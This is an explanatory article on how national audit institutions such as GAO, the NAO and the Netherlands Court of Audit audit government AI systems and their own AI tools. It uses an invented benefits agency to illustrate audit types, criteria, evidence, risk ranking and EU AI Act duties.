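# How supreme audit institutions audit government AI and check the AI they use themselves

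## What supreme audit institutions do and where AI enters their work

A supreme audit institution (SAI) is the independent national body that audits a government. It checks whether the government's accounts are accurate, whether officials followed the rules and whether public money achieved its purpose, and it usually reports to parliament. Government bodies now use artificial intelligence (AI) for tasks such as choosing which benefit claims to check, so SAIs have AI systems to audit. SAIs have also begun to use AI in their own audits, where they must show that any finding it helped to produce is sound.

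The SAI in the United States is the Government Accountability Office (GAO), a non-partisan agency that works for Congress. In the United Kingdom it is the National Audit Office (NAO), whose head, the Comptroller and Auditor General, is an officer of the House of Commons and not a civil servant. According to the NAO's *Who we are*, the office gives an opinion on around 400 sets of accounts a year and publishes around 60 reports on value for money. It examines how the government spent money in pursuing a policy's aims but does not question the aims themselves. Similarly, the Netherlands Court of Audit will report that a law is not working as intended but expresses no political opinions. Dutch ministers and members of parliament can ask it for an audit, and the court decides whether to do one.

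Audit institutions need access to information as well as independence. Section 8 of the British *National Audit Act 1983* gives the Comptroller and Auditor General a right to see documents "at all reasonable times". The Dutch court can demand confidential information from ministries and audit outside bodies with a public task, such as the national police. It has no right to inspect the revenue and spending of municipalities, even when they spend central government money. If a Dutch city ran its own welfare model, the court would probably have to ask for the city's cooperation to audit it.

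Practice also falls short of the law in many countries. OECD/IDI's *Strengthening the Independence of Supreme Audit Institutions* (2026) reports that fewer than half of the 166 SAIs surveyed in 2023 said they had full access to the information they needed, down from 70% in 2017. The report gives the 2023 share as both 44% and 46%.

Most SAIs can recommend changes but not order them, and the pressure to act on their recommendations comes from parliament and the public. In Britain, audited bodies must respond to the recommendations of parliament's Public Accounts Committee, which are often based on the NAO's work, but they can reject them. In Austria, according to SGI's *Independent Supervisory Bodies*, the parliamentary majority decides how to handle audit reports and sides with the cabinet in cases of doubt.

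Some SAIs are courts with binding powers. Since a 2023 reform, a chamber of France's Cour des comptes has judged public managers for serious financial misconduct and can penalise them, according to OECD/IDI. Its power to penalise managers is different from a power to switch off an AI model.

### Three audits of one system

The International Organisation of Supreme Audit Institutions (INTOSAI) sets common standards for SAIs. The basic one is ISSAI 100, *Fundamental Principles of Public-Sector Auditing* (2019), which sorts audits into three main types: financial, compliance and performance. Auditors check different things about the same AI system depending on the type of audit.

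In a hypothetical example, a benefits agency receives a million claims a year. A model scores each claim for how likely it is to contain an error, and officials check the 50,000 claims with the highest scores. They find errors in 10,000 of those, or 20%. A separate random sample suggests that about 4% of all claims, or 40,000, contain errors.

A financial audit checks whether the agency's accounts are free from material misstatement. An error is material if knowing about it would be likely to influence the people who use the accounts. The financial auditor examines the model only where it affects the figures, which it easily can. Suppose the accounts include an estimate of overpayments, and a clerk bases it on the claims that officials checked, 20% of which were wrong. The model picked those claims because they looked suspicious, so applying their error rate to all claims gives 200,000 wrong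 claims, five times the true number.

A compliance audit checks whether the agency follows the law, its own policies and any other rules that bind it. Auditors check whether the law allowed the agency to feed these data into a model, and whether the scoring discriminates by a protected characteristic, such as sex or ethnic origin, on which the law forbids discrimination. If the rules require an official to look at a claim before payment stops, auditors also check that this happens. The agency could fail all of these checks even if its accounts contained no errors.

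A performance audit examines economy, efficiency and effectiveness. The auditor may need to compare the model with the agency's old checklist rather than with random selection. Checking 50,000 claims at random would have found about 2,000 errors, while the model found 10,000. If the old checklist found 9,000, the model has added 1,000, and the auditor has to weigh that gain against the model's cost and the delay to the 40,000 claimants whose correct claims officials held up for checking.

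An SAI may combine the three types in one audit. They differ in who does the measuring. In a financial audit, the agency presents its accounts and the auditor tests them. In a performance audit, the auditor normally does the measuring. This matters for AI because an agency may never have worked out how often its model is wrong, and the auditor then has to produce that figure.

### Criteria, evidence and assurance

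Criteria are the benchmarks auditors use to judge what they find. INTOSAI asks that they be relevant, understandable, complete, reliable and objective, and they can come from laws, standards or good practice. Badly chosen criteria can undermine an audit of AI. Du reports in *The Use of Artificial Intelligence Techniques in Auditing* that the Oxford professor Helen Margetts warned that governments cannot release machine-learning systems that are "85% correct". "Percent correct" is a poor criterion, though the warning itself is hard to dispute. The invented agency's model wrongly flags 40,000 claims and misses 30,000, so it is right about 93% of claims, but a program that flagged nothing would be right about 96% of them.

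Audit evidence is any information the auditor uses to decide whether the criteria are met. It must be sufficient, which concerns quantity, and appropriate, which concerns quality: the evidence has to be relevant and reliable. For financial audits INTOSAI has adopted the international standards that private-sector auditors use, among them ISA 500 on evidence. The text now in force appears, with national adaptations, in IAASA's *International Standard on Auditing (Ireland) 500 Audit Evidence* (2023). Three of its points bear directly on AI:

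- More evidence may not make up for poor evidence. A log of a million scored claims is a weak basis for a finding if the agency deleted the rejected ones.
- When the audited body produced the information, the auditor must evaluate whether it is reliable enough, where necessary by testing that it is accurate and complete.
- Asking people questions is ordinarily not enough to show that a control works. A developer's word that officials review every flagged claim is a place to start.

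The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board, IAASB (2026), published a draft revision of ISA 500 on 5 August 2026 and is taking comments until 15 December. The draft would require auditors to *evaluate* the relevance and reliability of information, which they now need only consider. According to *IAASB Proposed International Standards on Audit Evidence & Risk Response* (2026), from Australia's standard-setter, the AUASB, the draft names accuracy, completeness, authenticity, absence of bias and credibility as attributes of reliability. It also treats information as audit evidence only once the auditor has applied audit procedures to it, which suggests that an AI tool's output would not count as evidence until then.

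The board chose to write principles rather than rules for particular technologies, so the new standard is unlikely to have a chapter on machine learning. IAASB's *Summary Work Plan for 2024-2027* (2026) sets the last quarter of 2027 as the target for the final text. With the proposed lead time of about 18 months, the new standard would first apply to financial years beginning around the middle of 2029.

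Assurance is the justified confidence that an audit gives its readers, and it has two levels. Reasonable assurance is high but not absolute, and the auditor states the conclusion positively, for example, that the agency's selection of claims complied with the law in all material respects. Limited assurance takes less work, and the auditor says only that nothing came to their attention to suggest that the selection broke the law. Reading the model's documentation and interviewing its developers might be enough for limited assurance, but reasonable assurance would require tests on actual claims. Some performance audit reports do not state a level of assurance, and INTOSAI then expects the auditor to explain how the findings and criteria lead to the conclusion.

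### Why the kind of system matters

The standard way for auditors to check a calculation in a computer system is to read the rules the program should follow and then redo the calculation. The FRC's *ISA (UK and Ireland) 500* (2013), an older edition from the British audit regulator, defines recalculation as checking the arithmetic of a record. It defines reperformance as the auditor independently carrying out a procedure or control that the organisation originally carried out itself. How much these methods can establish depends on the type of program.

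They work well with a **rule-based program**, which follows instructions written by people, such as "send a claim for checking if declared income is more than 10% below the tax record". The auditor can check that rule against the regulation, apply it to every claim and compare the results with the program's. Any mismatch means someone made an error. *Artificial Intelligence and Public Sector Auditing* (Genaro-Moya, López-Hernández and Godz, 2025) classes such "symbolic" systems as a type of AI, suited to simple processes that seldom change.

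Developers build a **machine-learning model** from past claims marked right or wrong, instead of writing out its rules. A fitting procedure adjusts a large set of numbers until the model's scores match those past results as closely as possible. An auditor could read every number and still not know why a claim scored 0.83, which is called the "black box" problem. Reperformance is still possible, but it proves less. If the agency kept the exact version of the model and the exact inputs, the auditor can usually get 0.83 again. That shows that the agency ran the model it claims to have run, but not whether the claim was wrong. To check that, the auditor needs ground truth, the correct answer for the case, established independently of the system. Estimating an error rate requires ground truth for enough cases. The estimate also becomes outdated, because claimants and benefit rules change while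 the model stays the same. The resulting loss of accuracy is called drift.

**Generative AI** produces text, code or images in response to instructions. Suppose the invented agency uses it to summarise claimants' letters for officials. The same letter can yield a different summary on a second run, because such systems commonly choose their words partly at random and the supplier may have replaced the model since last year. An auditor using reperformance can therefore expect a similar summary rather than an identical one. Several different summaries of a letter can be fair, but another that reads just as smoothly may leave out the claimant's disability. So the auditor has to decide beforehand what counts as an error, and then have people compare a sample of summaries with the original letters.

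An **AI agent** is a generative model that plans and carries out several steps with software tools. It might read a letter, look up the tax record, amend the file and draft the decision. Checking only the drafted decision could miss a wrong amendment, so the auditor needs a log of every step. The auditor also needs a copy of the system to run the task again, because the agent alters the records it works on. Small error rates also add up over many steps. If each of ten steps is right 98% of the time, and errors are independent and never corrected, the whole chain is right only about 82% of the time (0.98 to the tenth power).

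Jan Roar Beckstrom, chief data scientist at Norway's SAI, has argued that AI is an IT system, not magic, and that auditing IT systems is familiar work. That seems right for much of the work. Auditors know how to check access rights, change management and backups, which need checking in all four kinds of system. But when nobody wrote the rules a system follows, auditors can no longer compare the program's logic with the law line by line.

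### Two tasks with the same difficulties

Beckstrom was speaking at INTOSAI's world congress in October 2025, where delegates discussed both auditing government AI systems and relying on AI in their own audits. Du summarises a survey that Egypt's SAI presented there, which more than 60 SAIs answered. Of these, 92% believed that AI can improve audit results, 87% saw clear advantages for risk assessment, and 90% planned to integrate AI into their audits.

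These percentages measure what SAIs believe and intend. They don't show whether SAIs have tested the tools they plan to adopt, or whether audits that used AI reached better conclusions. The respondents may be the offices more interested in AI, since more SAIs (166) took part in the 2023 survey on independence. They also reported concerns, including about data quality and the transparency of algorithms.

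Verifying AI outputs is hard for both government agencies and audit offices. The invented agency's officials check only the claims that the model selects, so nobody learns the truth about the rest unless someone also checks a random sample. India's SAI used AI models on satellite images to estimate the height and species of trees in plantations that its staff could not reach. The lack of access also made the estimates difficult to check, and an auditor in that position would want to try the tool first on sites where someone can measure the trees. Kenya's SAI has a pilot that reviews financial statements from over 9,000 entities, doing in three to five seconds what used to take between half an hour and several days. Du reports the speed but no error rate, which an auditor would need before relying on the results.

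INTOSAI requires audit files detailed enough for an experienced auditor with no prior knowledge of the audit to follow the work, the evidence and the reasoning behind significant judgements. If a generative model helped, this would seem to mean keeping the instruction, the model version, the output and whatever the auditor changed. The agency has a parallel duty towards a claimant who loses a benefit and wants to know why. INTOSAI also holds an SAI solely responsible for its reports even when it uses the work of outside experts, and the same presumably applies when it uses software. Guidance on such tools is only now arriving. On 11 November 2026 the IAASB published the first of four guides on managing the quality of AI-enabled audit tools, according to ISCA's *International News*. The board aims to approve the full series by June 2027, according to IAASB's *Latest On Our Projects* (2026).

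Bias is the third shared difficulty, and often the least visible. If officials used to investigate some neighbourhoods more than others, the agency's records contain more known errors from those neighbourhoods, and officials who follow a model fitted to the records will return there. Removing ethnic origin from the data may not help, because a correlated variable, such as postcode, can act as a proxy for it. An audit office has the same problem if it uses a model fitted to its own past findings to choose which bodies or payments to examine. No claimant suffers directly, but the auditors keep examining the same areas and miss errors elsewhere in public spending.

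## Finding government AI systems and choosing which to audit

Auditors need to know which AI systems exist before they can choose one to examine, and governments often don't know themselves. Asked in a parliamentary question how many AI tools British central government was using, the minister Ian Murray replied in February 2026 that there was no single mandated mechanism for counting them, according to Parallel Parliament's *Government Departments* (2026). An SAI therefore usually has to make its own list. It decides what counts as AI, gathers names of systems from several sources, compares the sources, then ranks the systems and chooses which to audit.

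### Deciding what counts as AI

The European Union's AI Act defines an AI system as a machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate outputs such as predictions, recommendations or decisions. The Netherlands Court of Audit (Algemene Rekenkamer) used this definition when it counted the government's AI systems in 2024. In its report *Focus op AI bij de rijksoverheid* (2024), the court explains that it took the definition to mean programs that learn from data, which excluded simple decision trees that follow the wording of a benefits law. The court also left out military and national-security systems, and chatbots that officials use on personal accounts.

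Austria's SAI, the Rechnungshof Österreich, found the Act's wording vague enough to risk inconsistent use. Its *Künstliche Intelligenz in der Bundesverwaltung* (2025) describes how the four audited ministries had no shared definition of AI, so each reported whatever it regarded as AI.

Ordinary software is especially hard to classify. According to the National Audit Office's *Good practice guide for organisations using AI* (2026), Microsoft 365 and Google Workspace include AI tools by default, and other mainstream products run AI in the background, which users don't always notice. The Austrian auditors left standard office software out of their count. Norway's SAI counted off-the-shelf tools such as ChatGPT only if a public body had adapted them or built them into its own system, according to a committee document from the Storting, Norway's parliament.

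Such exclusions keep a list manageable, but they can hide risks. A caseworker might paste a claimant's letter into an AI office assistant and copy the answer into a decision, and a list that excludes office assistants would not show it. Leaving out rule-based programs can also hide risks, because a faulty rule can stop a thousand people's benefits as easily as a faulty model can. An auditor who checks compliance with the AI Act needs the Act's definition of AI. For an auditor mainly concerned with harm to claimants, it seems better to list every automated system that influences decisions and note the type of each.

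### Building the list

Public registers are the quickest source, but they can be very incomplete. The Dutch organisations named 433 AI systems to the court, and only 22 of them (5%) were in the government's public Algorithm Register. Organisations did not have to register every system, so the omissions were not necessarily breaches.

British departments publish records under the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, which is mandatory for central government. *Making the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) mandatory across government* (Data in government, 2025) gives 59 records in May 2025, and *UK Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard* gives 125 by April 2026. By the end of 2025 the government had met its target of publishing a record for every in-scope tool that departments had identified by March 2025. The target did not cover tools that departments had failed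 to identify or the tools of their associated public bodies.

A register may also grow because reporting has improved rather than because agencies are using more AI. US federal agencies reported nearly 70% more AI uses than a year earlier, according to the Center for Democracy & Technology (2026), a campaign group. It also found that the reporting was inconsistent and the risk classifications were unclear.

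Procurement records help auditors find systems that came from suppliers. Of the 287 Dutch systems in use or on trial, organisations had bought 83 and built 115 entirely themselves, so a search of contracts alone would probably miss many of the 115. It could also miss AI inside a larger software purchase. One organisation told the Netherlands Court of Audit that there was a real chance of bringing in AI without knowing it.

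Budgets are of limited use for finding AI systems. None of the four Austrian ministries had a separate AI budget, because AI was usually part of a bigger IT project, and they could only partly say what the AI portion cost. Spending approvals may be a better source. In Britain, a team that wants money for a tool covered by the transparency standard must first commit to publishing a record. Auditors could compare the approved requests with the published records and ask about any missing records.

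Questionnaires can uncover in-house tools and experiments. The Netherlands Court of Audit asked 70 organisations to fill in a form for each system they were using or had tried in the past five years, and all replied. It followed up on empty columns but did not check whether the answers were correct or complete. People can only report systems they know about. In its *International parallel audit on artificial intelligence*, the Swiss Federal Audit Office warns of "shadow IT", systems that staff develop outside authorised use and that a central IT department may not know about.

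### Comparing the sources

Asking a ministry again about its AI can add many items to the list, as happened in Austria. In 2023 the finance ministry paid the federal computing centre to survey AI across all ministries. The centre interviewed officials, who decided for themselves what to include. It listed 31 items, including an ethics guide, and only five belonged to the finance ministry. When the SAI asked again in June 2024, the finance ministry reported 26.

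The 2023 survey may not have missed all 21 systems. Ten of the 26 were feasibility tests, seven were still in development, and some may have been new. The survey had also mainly covered the ministries' head offices. But the finance ministry had nine systems in operation by June 2024, still more than the five in the survey.

Auditors can also use two overlapping lists to estimate how many systems are on neither. Suppose a questionnaire at the invented benefits agency identifies 30 systems and a search of its servers and contracts identifies 40, with 20 on both lists. The auditor then knows of 50 systems. The questionnaire identified 20 of the 40 systems found by the search, or half. If it also identified half of all the agency's systems, the agency has about 60 (30 divided by 0.5), and about ten are on neither list.

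This method, which ecologists use to count animals, assumes that the two lists are independent. They probably aren't, since a large, well-known system is likely to appear on both and an obscure one on neither. That makes the estimate too low, so the auditor should treat ten as a rough minimum.

### What the Dutch count found

Only 120 of the 433 systems were in use. Another 167 were experiments still under way, 141 had ended, and the status of five was unknown. Some ministries replied jointly, which left 69 respondents, of which 40 used AI, 15 were only experimenting and 14 had no experience with it. The police used the most systems (23), followed by the Employee Insurance Agency (10). The Netherlands Court of Audit reports that 88% of the organisations used no more than three systems, but that figure includes those that used none. Of the 40 that used AI, 32 (80%) used no more than three.

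The organisations did not know whether 42 of the 120 systems in use were meeting expectations. For more than half of the 287 systems in use or on trial, the organisation had not assessed the risks (81 systems) or did not know whether it had (74 systems). Some organisations said their experiments were too early to assess, which is reasonable for a new trial, but a third of the systems that organisations themselves rated as high-risk also had no assessment.

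Those ratings come from the AI Act, which bans systems with unacceptable risk, sets strict requirements for high-risk ones, requires openness about limited-risk ones and adds no duties for minimal-risk ones. The organisations rated 155 of their 287 systems as minimal, 60 as limited and 30 as high, and did not know the risk class of the other 42. Each public body is responsible for classifying its own systems, as the Dutch government confirmed to parliament. Ewout Irrgang, vice-president of the Netherlands Court of Audit, says in the court's *AI deployed chiefly to increase efficiency of internal processes* that "there's an incentive to classify an AI system as minimal risk".

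The count does not show how often organisations acted on that incentive, because the court did not reclassify any systems. The court did find three organisations that used AI to compare fingerprints but rated its risk differently, as minimal, limited and high. All three ratings could be right, since the Act's risk classes depend on what a system is used for. An auditor would have to examine each use to check them.

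The closest thing to a later Dutch count is the Algorithm Register, which grew from 675 algorithms on 1 January 2025 to 1,000 later that year, according to a government letter to parliament. Its total isn't comparable with the Algemene Rekenkamer's count, because the register also includes algorithms that are not AI and the government encourages local authorities to use it. Ministries promised that by the end of 2025 they would register the high-risk AI systems they use. The court has meanwhile turned to particular organisations, and said in a letter about its work on the 2025 financial year that it was examining algorithms at Customs and at the police, the biggest user in its count.

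### Audits of preparedness

Some SAIs have examined whether governments are ready for AI rather than whether a given system works. *Parallel Audit on AI* (2026), from the European Organisation of Supreme Audit Institutions (EUROSAI), covers 12 countries. Israel's SAI led the work, which ran from May 2024 to December 2025. The 12 SAIs used a common set of more than 92 questions on nine topics, including strategy, budgets, regulation, security and staff.

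Five of the 11 countries that answered the question on budgets had a clearly defined budget for AI. About half the countries had published guidelines, although all had a body responsible for oversight. Five of the ten that answered had surveyed AI use across government.

The countries measured results poorly. Although 56% had no mechanism for evaluating AI projects, 78% reported that AI had made them more productive, so some governments are probably reporting gains that they have no regular way to measure. Of the six countries that named the indicators they use, five track productivity or workload and only two track accuracy or other aspects of model performance. A ministry could therefore record that a model saves officials an hour a day without finding out how often the model is wrong.

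Many of these percentages are based on answers from between six and 11 countries, because not every SAI could get an answer to every question. A single country can therefore shift a result by nine percentage points or more. Many questions were also open-ended, and the auditors grouped the answers under common terms, which may hide differences between countries.

National audits found similar gaps. The four Austrian ministries described their 35 applications and projects in 20 documents. Only one document mentioned a written AI-specific risk classification, and none mentioned AI-specific standards or certification.

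In Norway, Riksrevisjonen's *Bruk av kunstig intelligens i staten* (2024) found that coordination was weak and that more than half of the state bodies examined had no experience with AI. Teknisk Ukeblad's *Dobling av KI-bruk i staten på halvannet år* reports that 70% of state bodies now use AI in their daily work, up from 34% in autumn 2023. The newer survey may include office chatbots that the auditors left out, so the two sets of figures are hard to compare.

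The National Audit Office's *Use of artificial intelligence in government* (2024) found that 37% of the British government bodies that responded to its survey had deployed AI, with 74 uses between them. Horton's *AI not widely used in government* (2024) reports that the survey, from autumn 2023, covered 87 bodies, 70% of which were piloting or planning AI. Compare the Cloud's *Every UK Government Department Now Uses AI* reports a more recent survey of 30 departments, all of which used AI, up from 81% a year earlier. This evidence is weaker because it comes from a trade website, and its figure for "use" does not distinguish drafting emails from selecting benefit claims.

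An audit of preparedness can show whether anyone is in charge, whether staff have the skills they need and whether the government knows which AI systems it uses, but not whether a particular system gives correct or fair results. The Swiss auditors concluded that their government's initiatives provide a firm foundation for adopting AI, but a model in one Swiss office could still be inaccurate. The Austrian audit explicitly excluded technical testing.

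An audit of selected systems, such as the Dutch court's earlier audit of nine algorithms, can establish how those systems work and whether they meet the criteria. It is much weaker evidence about the rest of government, because auditors tend to choose the systems that worry them most. The share that fail is therefore likely to be higher than in a random selection.

### Choosing between four systems

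Suppose the invented benefits agency has four systems on the auditor's list:

- The claim-scoring model holds up 50,000 claims a year so that officials can check them.
- A record matcher, also a machine-learning model, judges whether entries in two databases belong to the same person. If it links a claimant to a record of a new job or a death, it stops the payment before any official has looked. This happens to 20,000 people a year.
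- A chatbot on the agency's website answers 400,000 people a year.
- A generative tool summarises 600,000 letters a year for officials, who then make the decisions.

The auditor scores each system from 1 (low) to 4 (high) on the number of people affected, the harm an error could do, the degree of automation and the number of complaints. The harm score covers how severe the harm would be and how hard it would be to reverse.

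| Invented system | People | Harm | Automation | Complaints | Total | Total with harm doubled | Agency's own label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Record matcher | 2 | 4 | 4 | 2 | 12 | 16 | Minimal risk |
| Claim-scoring model | 2 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 10 | 13 | High risk |
| Chatbot | 3 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 12 | 13 | Limited risk |
| Letter summariser | 4 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 9 | 11 | Limited risk |

The record matcher has the highest score for harm because a family that misses its rent could lose its home, and a later repayment wouldn't undo that. The chatbot gets the most complaints, mainly from people who found it unhelpful. Hardly anyone complains about the letter summariser, but claimants may not know it exists, so the lack of complaints is poor evidence that it works well.

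On a simple total, the chatbot and the record matcher tie, which seems wrong given the harm each can do to a claimant. Doubling the score for harm separates them. The weights are judgements, so the auditor should record them and check whether other reasonable weights change the order. Here the record matcher comes first, but the auditor still has to choose between the claim-scoring model and the chatbot for a second audit.

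An auditor who looked only at systems labelled high-risk would have chosen the claim-scoring model and missed the record matcher. The agency called the matcher minimal-risk because it "only compares records", but the Act classifies systems by their use, not their technique. The Dutch court gives systems that assess access to benefits as an example of high risk, and a tool that stops benefit payments looks much closer to that than to minimal risk. So the auditor should leave the label out of the score, ask for the written reasoning behind it and compare that reasoning with what happens to claimants. If the label doesn't fit the use, the mismatch is itself worth reporting.

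The other scores can also mislead if they rest on what the agency says. Suppose the agency claims that an official reviews every match before a payment stops. The matcher's score for automation would fall from 4 to 2 and its weighted total from 16 to 14, only one point ahead of the next two systems. The auditor can check the claim before choosing a system, for instance by comparing the times of matches and stopped payments. If payments stop within seconds of a match, in the middle of the night, probably no one reviewed the matches.

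An SAI with enough staff for three audits could take the top two systems in the ranking and draw the third at random from the rest of the list. If the third turns out to be doing serious harm, the scoring has missed something and the auditor should revise it before the next round.

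## Choosing the criteria

After choosing to audit the invented agency's record matcher, the auditor has to decide what to judge it against, because an auditor can report a failing only if the agency fell short of a standard that applied to it. If no law, policy or contract required the agency to measure how often the matcher is wrong, the auditor can report that nobody measured it, but the agency can fairly reply that nobody had asked it to.

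Many governments had no standards for AI when SAIs started to audit it. The Netherlands Court of Audit's *An Audit of 9 Algorithms used by the Dutch Government* (2022) reports that the Dutch government had no framework of basic requirements for algorithms, a term the court uses for rule-based programs as well as AI. *Developing an Audit Framework for Algorithms* (Meijer-van Leijsen, Verhulst and colleagues) adds that the government's internal audit service and the country's professional bodies for accountants and IT auditors were eager to audit algorithms but struggled with the lack of methods and guidelines.

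An SAI in this position can look for existing law that covers the system, hold the agency to its own promises, or write criteria based on good practice. Writing criteria is awkward because the SAI then judges ministries by its own rules. The Dutch court reduced this problem by drafting its framework with many government organisations and publishing it the year before using it to judge the nine algorithms.

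Much of the Dutch framework also came from existing standards, such as the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and frameworks for IT general controls, the basic controls on access, changes and backups. The court's staff found the questions about models and data the hardest to write, because most of what is new about algorithms is in those areas, so there was the least to borrow from existing standards.

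### Four sets of audit questions

SAIs have published at least four instruments that auditors can use. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2021) is a framework for auditors, outside assessors and the managers who run AI systems. It has 31 key practices under four principles: governance, data, performance and monitoring. For each practice it gives questions to ask, audit procedures and types of evidence to collect.

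One of the practices is to set an acceptable range of drift. At the invented agency, the auditor could ask how far the record matcher's accuracy may fall before someone has to act. The auditor would get the written limit, compare it with the past year's monitoring results, and look for a record of what the agency did about each month outside the limit.

GAO included a practice if at least two sources had noted its importance, according to a passage that MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, quotes from the framework. GAO drew the questions from an expert forum, interviews and documents, and based the procedures on the kinds of evidence named in US government auditing standards. The practices are therefore a fair record of what experts agreed on in 2021, but this method doesn't show whether agencies that follow them make fewer mistakes.

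The SAIs of Finland, Germany, the Netherlands, Norway and the United Kingdom published a white paper, *Auditing machine learning algorithms*, in 2020 and updated it in 2023. Brazil's SAI later joined them. The German SAI, the Bundesrechnungshof, calls it the first internationally agreed white paper on such audits in its own *White Paper on Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence*. The joint paper includes a catalogue of audit topics, risks and tests, and a spreadsheet that auditors can use to build a questionnaire for a particular audit.

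Auditors can ask whether the agency compared its model with alternatives. *Auditing Machine Learning Algorithms*, Beckstrom's summary of the white paper, suggests training and testing other models to check the agency's choice. If a short checklist picked out wrong claims as accurately as the invented agency's scoring model does, the agency would have made its decisions harder to explain without any gain in accuracy. Auditors can also check that developers kept the data used to build the model separate from the data used to test it. A model tested on the cases used to build it usually looks more accurate than it will be on new ones.

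The white paper's publishers seem to differ on how much an auditor has to know. The paper is for auditors with some knowledge of quantitative methods. Beckstrom writes that they do not necessarily need highly specialised technical knowledge if the agency has good documentation and staff who understand the model. The National Audit Office, in its own account of the paper, says that auditors need to understand common coding languages, how developers implement models, and the basics of cloud services. The knowledge needed probably depends on the test. An auditor can review documents without writing code, but somebody on the team has to write code to train a rival model.

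The Netherlands Court of Audit published the Dutch framework in *Understanding algorithms* in January 2021. It covers governance and accountability, model and data, privacy, IT general controls, and ethics. The court meant it for both auditors and organisations that run algorithms, and it applies to simple programs as well as machine learning. The court tried it on three algorithms, ranging from decision trees (chains of yes-or-no questions) to neural networks (complex machine-learning models) for recognising faces. Meijer-van Leijsen and colleagues report that it worked for all three, although the algorithms differed greatly.

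A typical question about IT general controls is who has access to the algorithm and its data. The auditor could compare the list of accounts with permission to change the record matcher against the staff list and people's current duties. An account belonging to a consultant who left last spring would be a finding, which the auditor could make without knowing how the matcher works.

The newest of the four is the Swiss Federal Audit Office's *Artificial Intelligence Audit*, a guide dated 20 May 2026 for audits of the Swiss federal administration. It has three risk dimensions, which contain 13 risk areas:

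- trustworthiness: fairness, autonomy, responsibility, transparency, reliability, security and data protection
- cost-effectiveness: strategy, benefits, system integration and data management
- competencies: staff skills and organisational change.

For each area, the guide lists questions about the planning, development and operation of a system. Auditors don't have to cover every area in equal depth, but they must record in the audit plan why they gave some areas priority over others.

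Unlike GAO's framework, the guide has no separate audit procedures, so auditors have to design the tests themselves. One of its questions is whether the agency has specified what it will do if a system misses its reliability requirements. The AI system in the guide's running example, which helps to select job applicants, misses such a requirement. Under the plan, it should correctly pre-select at least 90% of applications, but the model reaches 85% in testing. The agency puts it into use anyway and sets an alarm to go off if accuracy falls below 80%.

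The guide does not comment on the gap. An auditor should ask who approved the launch at 85%, and why the alarm is set ten points below the target. The percentages may measure different things, but in that case the agency has no test result for its own requirement.

SAIs can also combine the instruments. The Office of the Auditor General of Norway's *Framework for the assessment of responsible AI* draws its questions from the white paper and the Dutch framework. For each system, the auditors rated the answer to each question low (0), medium (0.5) or high (1), then converted the ratings into a percentage for each ethical principle.

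Such a score can hide a serious failure. The framework has six questions on equal treatment, and one of them is whether the data and model lead to discrimination. A system that did well on the other five and badly on that one would still score 83%. The Norwegian office calls the result an "activity level" and notes that a low or medium rating may be good enough for some systems. That reading seems right, because the percentage mostly reflects how much the agency has done about a risk. An auditor should report a finding of discrimination separately from any average.

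### What the instruments share and leave out

The four instruments overlap a great deal, so auditors using different ones would probably reach many of the same findings. Under any of them, an auditor would ask whether the system has a clear purpose, who is responsible for it, whether its data suit the task, how well it performs and whether anyone monitors it.

They would also run into the same problem. GAO wants agencies to define an acceptable range of drift, and the Swiss guide requires a minimum level of reliability, but neither gives a figure. No general framework could, because the acceptable error rate depends on the system's use, and a wrong answer from a chatbot does much less harm than a wrongly stopped benefit. An auditor using these frameworks can report that an agency never set a limit. To report that the error rate is too high, the auditor needs a limit from another source, such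 as the agency's business case.

None of GAO's 31 practices and none of the Dutch framework's five headings is about cost. Four of the Swiss guide's 13 risk areas cover cost-effectiveness, with questions about indirect costs such as training and about whether the agency recorded a baseline before it introduced the system. The Swiss guide is therefore probably the best starting point for a performance audit.

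Generative AI is the largest gap in the criteria. GAO and the Dutch court wrote their frameworks before government offices began to use chatbots widely. The Norwegian questions, which draw on the updated white paper, mostly suit a model that sorts cases into categories and whose developers can describe its training data. An agency that rents a text generator from a supplier may not know what data it was trained on. Even the Swiss guide of 2026 does not mention generative AI by name, though it includes a question that suits AI agents, on whether the agency has defined and documented what AI components may do when they intervene in other systems.

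GAO has nevertheless kept its framework in use. In 2025 it referred the Department of Veterans Affairs to the framework in work on the department's use of generative AI, and GAO (2026) lists it among the foundations of GAO's own AI strategy. Meanwhile, the amount of AI to audit has grown. According to GAO's *Generative AI Use and Management at Federal Agencies* (2025), 11 agencies reported 1,110 uses of AI of all kinds in 2024, up from 571 in 2023. *AI Auditing*, by Brand, Hoffmann and colleagues, one of whom works at Brazil's SAI, proposes a newer framework for SAIs that addresses the particular challenges of generative AI.

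Until SAIs agree on criteria for generated text, an auditor can often derive them from duties unrelated to AI. At the invented agency, for example, the law might already require officials to consider any disability that a claimant mentions. If the tool that summarises claimants' letters leaves out a disability, the official will probably break that law, so the auditor can count the omission as an error however well the summary reads. The auditor still has to agree with the agency on how many such errors are acceptable.

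### What the EU AI Act adds

Binding law gives auditors a stronger basis for audit criteria than good practice does. The EU's AI Act sets requirements for high-risk systems, and auditors can easily turn four of them into criteria.

Under Article 11, the provider of a high-risk system must write technical documentation before the system goes into use and keep it up to date. The provider is the organisation that develops the system, or has it developed, and supplies it or puts it into service under its own name. Article 12 requires the system to be able to record events automatically. The organisation that uses the system, which the Act calls the deployer, must keep the logs under its control for at least six months. That period is short for an auditor examining the previous year. If the auditor arrived in March, a deployer that kept logs only for the minimum period would have none from before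 September.

Article 14 requires high-risk systems to be designed so that people can oversee them, override their output and stop them. The deployer must assign this oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Under Article 27, a public body must assess the effect on fundamental rights before it first uses most kinds of high-risk system. The assessment must cover who is likely to be affected, how the system could harm them, how people will oversee it and what the body will do if the harm occurs.

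An agency that builds its own model is both provider and deployer, so it has all four duties. An agency that buys a model can expect the supplier to write the documentation but remains responsible for its own logs, oversight and rights assessment.

None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start in August 2026 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include decisions on public benefits, recruitment and law enforcement. The EU then amended the Act through a law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. The Council adopted it on 29 June 2026 (*EU AI Act*, by the law firm Shumaker), and it entered into force on 27 July (*The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today*, by the law firm Lewis Silkin, 2026).

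The rules for Annex III systems now apply from 2 December 2027, according to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence* by AKOS, Slovenia's regulator. *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, by the law firm Cuatrecasas, specifies that the new date covers sections 1 to 3 of the Act's third chapter, which contain all four duties. Other high-risk systems have until 2028.

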